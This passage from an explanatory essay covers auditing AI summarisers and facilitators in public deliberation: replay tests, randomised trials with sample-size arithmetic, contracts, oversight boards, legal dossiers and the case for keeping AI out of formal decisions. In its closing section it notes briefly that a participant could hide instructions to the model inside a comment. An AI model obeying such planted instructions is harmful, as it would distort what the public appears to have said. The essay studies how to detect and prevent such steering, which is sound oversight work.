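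That right is weaker when the dispute is serious. Forcing the whole group to reconsider a text would take about 20% of active participants, or 40 people, so the 12 would need 28 more people to join them. People can challenge only a clause that misrepresents them, so someone whose opinion is missing altogether has nothing to challenge, although a right to report an omission would be easy to add.

Zaghouani warns that "transparency can become performative" if an institution installs these features but does not respond to what people report. An operator could also show provenance selectively or write drafts that score well on diversity without taking minorities seriously. The blueprint therefore includes independent auditors with access to the logs, and exit surveys that ask participants whether anyone dealt properly with their challenges. Zaghouani considers such a system inappropriate where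 participants have no real influence over the outcome.

Zaghouani proposes a trial comparing the full system with human facilitation, with ordinary AI mediation, and with versions that lack either provenance or challenges. With 750 participants, it would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000, which is low enough that a council could reasonably ask for this kind of evidence before buying such a system.

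### Replay tests for summaries

In a replay test, an auditor runs the same contributions again under different conditions to see whether the summary changes. For the bus depot, the auditor would need all the comments, the operator's prompt and the exact version of the model. The auditor first repeats the official set-up, say 20 times, to learn how much the summary varies when nothing is changed. The auditor then changes one thing at a time, by shuffling the comments, replacing the prompt with a plain one or switching to another company's model.

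Before seeing any of these summaries, two people would read a sample of the comments and list the points a fair summary might mention. Others would then check every summary against the list without knowing which set-up had produced it. Zaghouani recommends having people make such judgements, citing a study of mental-health advice in which AI judges consistently overrated AI-written answers.

Suppose the price of the town's parking app appears in 17 of 20 summaries written with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 written with the operator's. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the prompt is very probably the cause. The test would not show why the operator worded the prompt that way, or which summary is better. Leaving out the price may be sensible if only five of the 2,000 comments mention it, so someone would have to go back and count them.

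An operator can also influence the summary without changing the prompt, by generating several versions and publishing the most convenient one. If a point appears in half of all summaries, an operator who generates five has a 97% chance of getting at least one without it. A replay test would not detect this, since half of the reruns would omit the point too. The remedy is to decide in advance which run will count, such as the first, and to log every run.

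Lazar and Manuali expect that changing the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choices, would often change the result considerably. This is a good reason to compare many runs instead of trying to reproduce a single one. Doing so need not cost much, since a hundred runs on the Bowling Green ideas should have cost less than $400, though someone would also have needed time to read them.

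Access is a bigger obstacle than money, because the operator may refuse to release the prompt or the developer may have withdrawn the model. A replay test also can't detect a bias that every tested model shares, or steering that happened before anyone commented, such as instructions that ruled out parking as a subject.

### Randomised tests for live facilitators

An auditor has to compare many groups, because participants can't forget what they have heard and start the discussion again. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would get the AI facilitator, and the rest would get a human facilitator, the AI with a different prompt, or no facilitator. Every group would receive the same question, briefing and amount of time, and participants would vote privately before and after the discussion.

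The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues are a useful model, but they calculated how many groups they needed to detect changes in agreement, not changes in where the money went. For a test of steering with separate groups for each version, the standard formula is:

groups per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ shift²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. SD, the standard deviation, measures how much the groups' results differ from one another. If SD were 20 percentage points, for example, detecting a shift of 5.5 points would take about 208 groups per version (2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 30.25).

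| Groups per version | People in total, in groups of six | Smallest shift the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 25 points |
| 20 | 240 | 18 points |
| 50 | 600 | 11 points |
| 100 | 1,200 | 8 points |
| 208 | 2,496 | 5.5 points |

Participant payments alone for a one-hour discussion with 2,496 people would come to about $37,000 at the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid. In a city with 20,000 adults, the organisers would have to recruit one adult in eight. If they recruited only 240 people, they would miss a 5.5-point shift about six times out of seven. The city could then truthfully announce that it had found no significant steering, but this would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

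Auditors can test fewer groups if they adjust for people's opinions before the discussion, which predict part of their final vote. If the correlation between the groups' starting and final results is 0.7, the number of groups needed falls by about half, from 208 to 106 per version. A test with many possible outcomes needs more groups. With nine charities instead of one proposal, a simple correction for multiple comparisons would raise the number from 208 to about 346.

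Cities could also pool their results. Twenty-one cities that each ran ten groups per version would together have enough groups. The groups would have to discuss the same question, or similar ones, because a facilitator might raise support for a cycle lane in one city and lower support for a car park in another, and the two shifts could cancel out in the average. A small city would usually do better to rely on a large test that has already been run, provided the vendor did not run it alone.

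### Separating the vendor from the evaluator

Jigsaw evaluated its own tool in Bowling Green, and large platforms in the EU pick and pay their own auditors. It would be better if the body commissioning the deliberation chose the evaluator, or if several cities paid a university from a shared fund to do the evaluation.

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes a demanding standard. Public bodies could use a tool only if independent tests showed that it preserves dissenting and uncommon contributions about as well as human summarisers do. This would give vendors a strong reason to fix tools that lose such contributions. But human summarisers also vary in how well they preserve them, so the standard would have to specify how skilled the summarisers were and how much time they had.

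An evaluator needs legal access to the system, and the contract usually has to provide it. Weinberg writes that public bodies routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly, and accept accountability terms they can't enforce. The article names no contracts, so it's hard to judge how common this is, but the claim is plausible because few councils employ anyone who could do such an audit, and public-sector pay makes it difficult to hire someone who could.

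A useful contract would name the model version, require a log of every prompt, setting and run, and give the evaluator access to all of it. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montréal, also includes rules for recommissioning a system over time and sunset clauses, under which permission to use the system expires unless the city renews it. If the contract fixes the version, the city may miss improvements or find that the developer has withdrawn the model. A sensible compromise is to allow updates only between deliberations, with a replay test after each update.

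### Parallel vendors, public ownership and boards drawn by lot

A council could hire two vendors to summarise the same comments independently and publish both reports. If one vendor's filter had removed every comment about parking, the difference between the reports would be obvious. In live discussions, the council could assign groups to the two vendors at random, which would also provide data for a randomised test. The comparison works poorly if both vendors use the same underlying model. The council might also quote only the report it preferred, so it should commit to answering both.

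Public ownership would remove the vendor's commercial interest. Weinberg compares private control of deliberation software to privatising election machinery, and wants governments and foundations to fund open-source platforms under democratic control. Enríquez and colleagues also describe open-source platforms as a public good that communities can inspect and adapt. However, a government that owns the software still has an interest in what the public appears to say, as in Engaged California. A public platform may also run on a private company's model.

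An oversight board drawn by lot would be harder for the government or a vendor to fill with allies. For example, 12 residents could have the power to order a replay test, see the rejected comments and publish what they found. They would need technical advice, and whoever supplied it could influence which problems they noticed, so the board should be able to choose its own advisers. Mushkani's thesis also proposes a form of citizen oversight by "deliberative cells".

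Belgium's German-speaking community has had a similar body for human-run assemblies since 2019. Members of this permanent citizens' council are drawn by lot from people who have already sat in an assembly. The council chooses the assemblies' topics and follows up on their recommendations. It shows that a board of this kind can hold real power over the agenda, although it wasn't designed to audit software.

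### A record that a court could review

All of these arrangements depend on someone keeping good records. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes legally requiring American federal agencies to do so. Caputo also describes the danger of "infrastructural capture", in which vendors that build and maintain systems for public participation in government gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them.

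Under the proposal, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it relied on when making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would explain what the system does and how far officials rely on it. It would also record the data, test results, changes to the system, the officials responsible and anything the vendor refuses to disclose. Because the dossier would form part of the official record, people who sued the agency could use it as evidence.

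An agency would also have to update the dossier and give public notice when a change to the model substantially affected its results, its reasoning or the people concerned. California's new law has no such rule. A replay test would be a natural way to detect these effects. Caputo's list of changes to record includes retraining and new data but not changes to prompts, so a legislature adapting it for deliberation should add them.

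Courts would normally accept the technical side of an agency's work if independent auditors had verified it, although a challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw. But an agency could earn this protection with complete paperwork about a biased system. Caputo also accepts that if auditing costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, the dossier will become another layer of procedure. Federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If a dossier for each high-impact use took two weeks to write, all of them would take one person about 20 years, which is manageable across the whole federal government.

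A court that found a serious flaw could send the decision back to the agency, cancel it or order a particular repair. If a vendor claimed that its system was a trade secret, the court could let the other side's experts examine it in confidence. A flawed summary is fairly easy to repair, because the comments still exist and someone can summarise them again, but a steered discussion is much harder, because its participants may already have changed their minds. The agency would then have to convene new groups or give the result less weight. Many deliberations produce only advice, and a court may have nothing to review unless the government relies on that advice in a formal decision.

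| Remedy | Main cost | Who would probably resist | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluator | Days of work for a summary, thousands of participants for a live facilitator | Vendors that expect poor results | EU platform audits, though companies choose their auditors |
| Fixed model version and logs | Legal work and delayed improvements | Vendors and model developers | California's office logs its prompts and model versions voluntarily |
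| Parallel vendors | Up to twice the fees | Finance departments and the existing vendor | Researchers' unofficial second analysis of the Grand Débat |
| Public ownership | Permanent technical staff | Private vendors and finance ministries | Join in Taiwan and Consult in the United Kingdom |
| Board drawn by lot | Payments to members and independent advice | Officials who would lose control of the process | The citizens' council in Belgium, which doesn't oversee AI |
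| Reviewable record | Staff time to write and update it | Busy agencies and vendors with trade secrets | Federal lists of AI uses, which are much less detailed |

A small city could start with the fixed version and the logs, since they cost little and every later test depends on them. Parallel summaries would make sense for an unusually divisive question. Public ownership is realistic mainly for a national government or a group of cities that can share the staff.

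### Should AI stay out of formal decisions?

Lazar and Manuali would limit the damage from steering by keeping language models "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They argue that a democratic procedure has to give the losers a reason to accept the result. A majority vote does this well because everyone understands it and anyone can ask for a recount. When a model combines people's opinions into a statement, nobody can inspect the rule it applied or be sure there was no bias or interference. For example, a participant could hide instructions to the model inside a comment.

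One system that Lazar and Manuali criticize uses GPT-4 to write new statements and predict who will support them. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali point to the other 16%, and suspect that people would be harder to please if the statement were going to affect their lives. They also doubt that democracies lack proposals. National politics may have enough of them, but five residents with an hour to discuss a bus depot could easily overlook a good compromise.

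They would still welcome better AI tools for translation, content moderation and finding information. They also think language models could help governments summarise public comments, once researchers have worked out what a good summary requires. They would hold a model to a higher standard than a human summariser, because a model's error can spread to many more consultations and no one can hold the model accountable for it.

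Enríquez and colleagues argue for wider use of AI. They point out that town halls favour people with free time and confidence, and argue that AI could help people with little education or a different first language to take part. They add that the realistic alternative is often social media designed to hold people's attention. They want people to approve any text an AI writes for them, and to see several options instead of one recommendation. They also want the AI to be optional and designed to slow people down enough to think. They accept that the evidence shows only that parts of this approach can work in carefully designed settings.

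Enríquez and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali with approval and, like them, want to keep AI at a distance from formal decisions. They disagree mainly about organised deliberation. Lazar and Manuali think that people's reluctance to give up their time is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators, and that compromise depends on meeting face to face. Enríquez and colleagues reply that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results, and the Finnish trial of Stanford's platform gives this claim some support.

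An arm's-length rule would require little change where people already do the voting. Taiwan's 2024 assembly worked roughly this way during the event, since participants recorded their own opinions in questionnaires. Vendors that sell tools for writing or ranking recommendations would probably oppose the rule, as might officials who want a finished recommendation quickly.

It is hard to decide where a formal decision begins, and Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that there is no sharp line. A councillor who reads only an AI summary before voting on the depot still casts her own vote, but the summary has determined which arguments she knows about. If it leaves out the parking app, the council could never hear about it, even with no AI involved in the vote itself.
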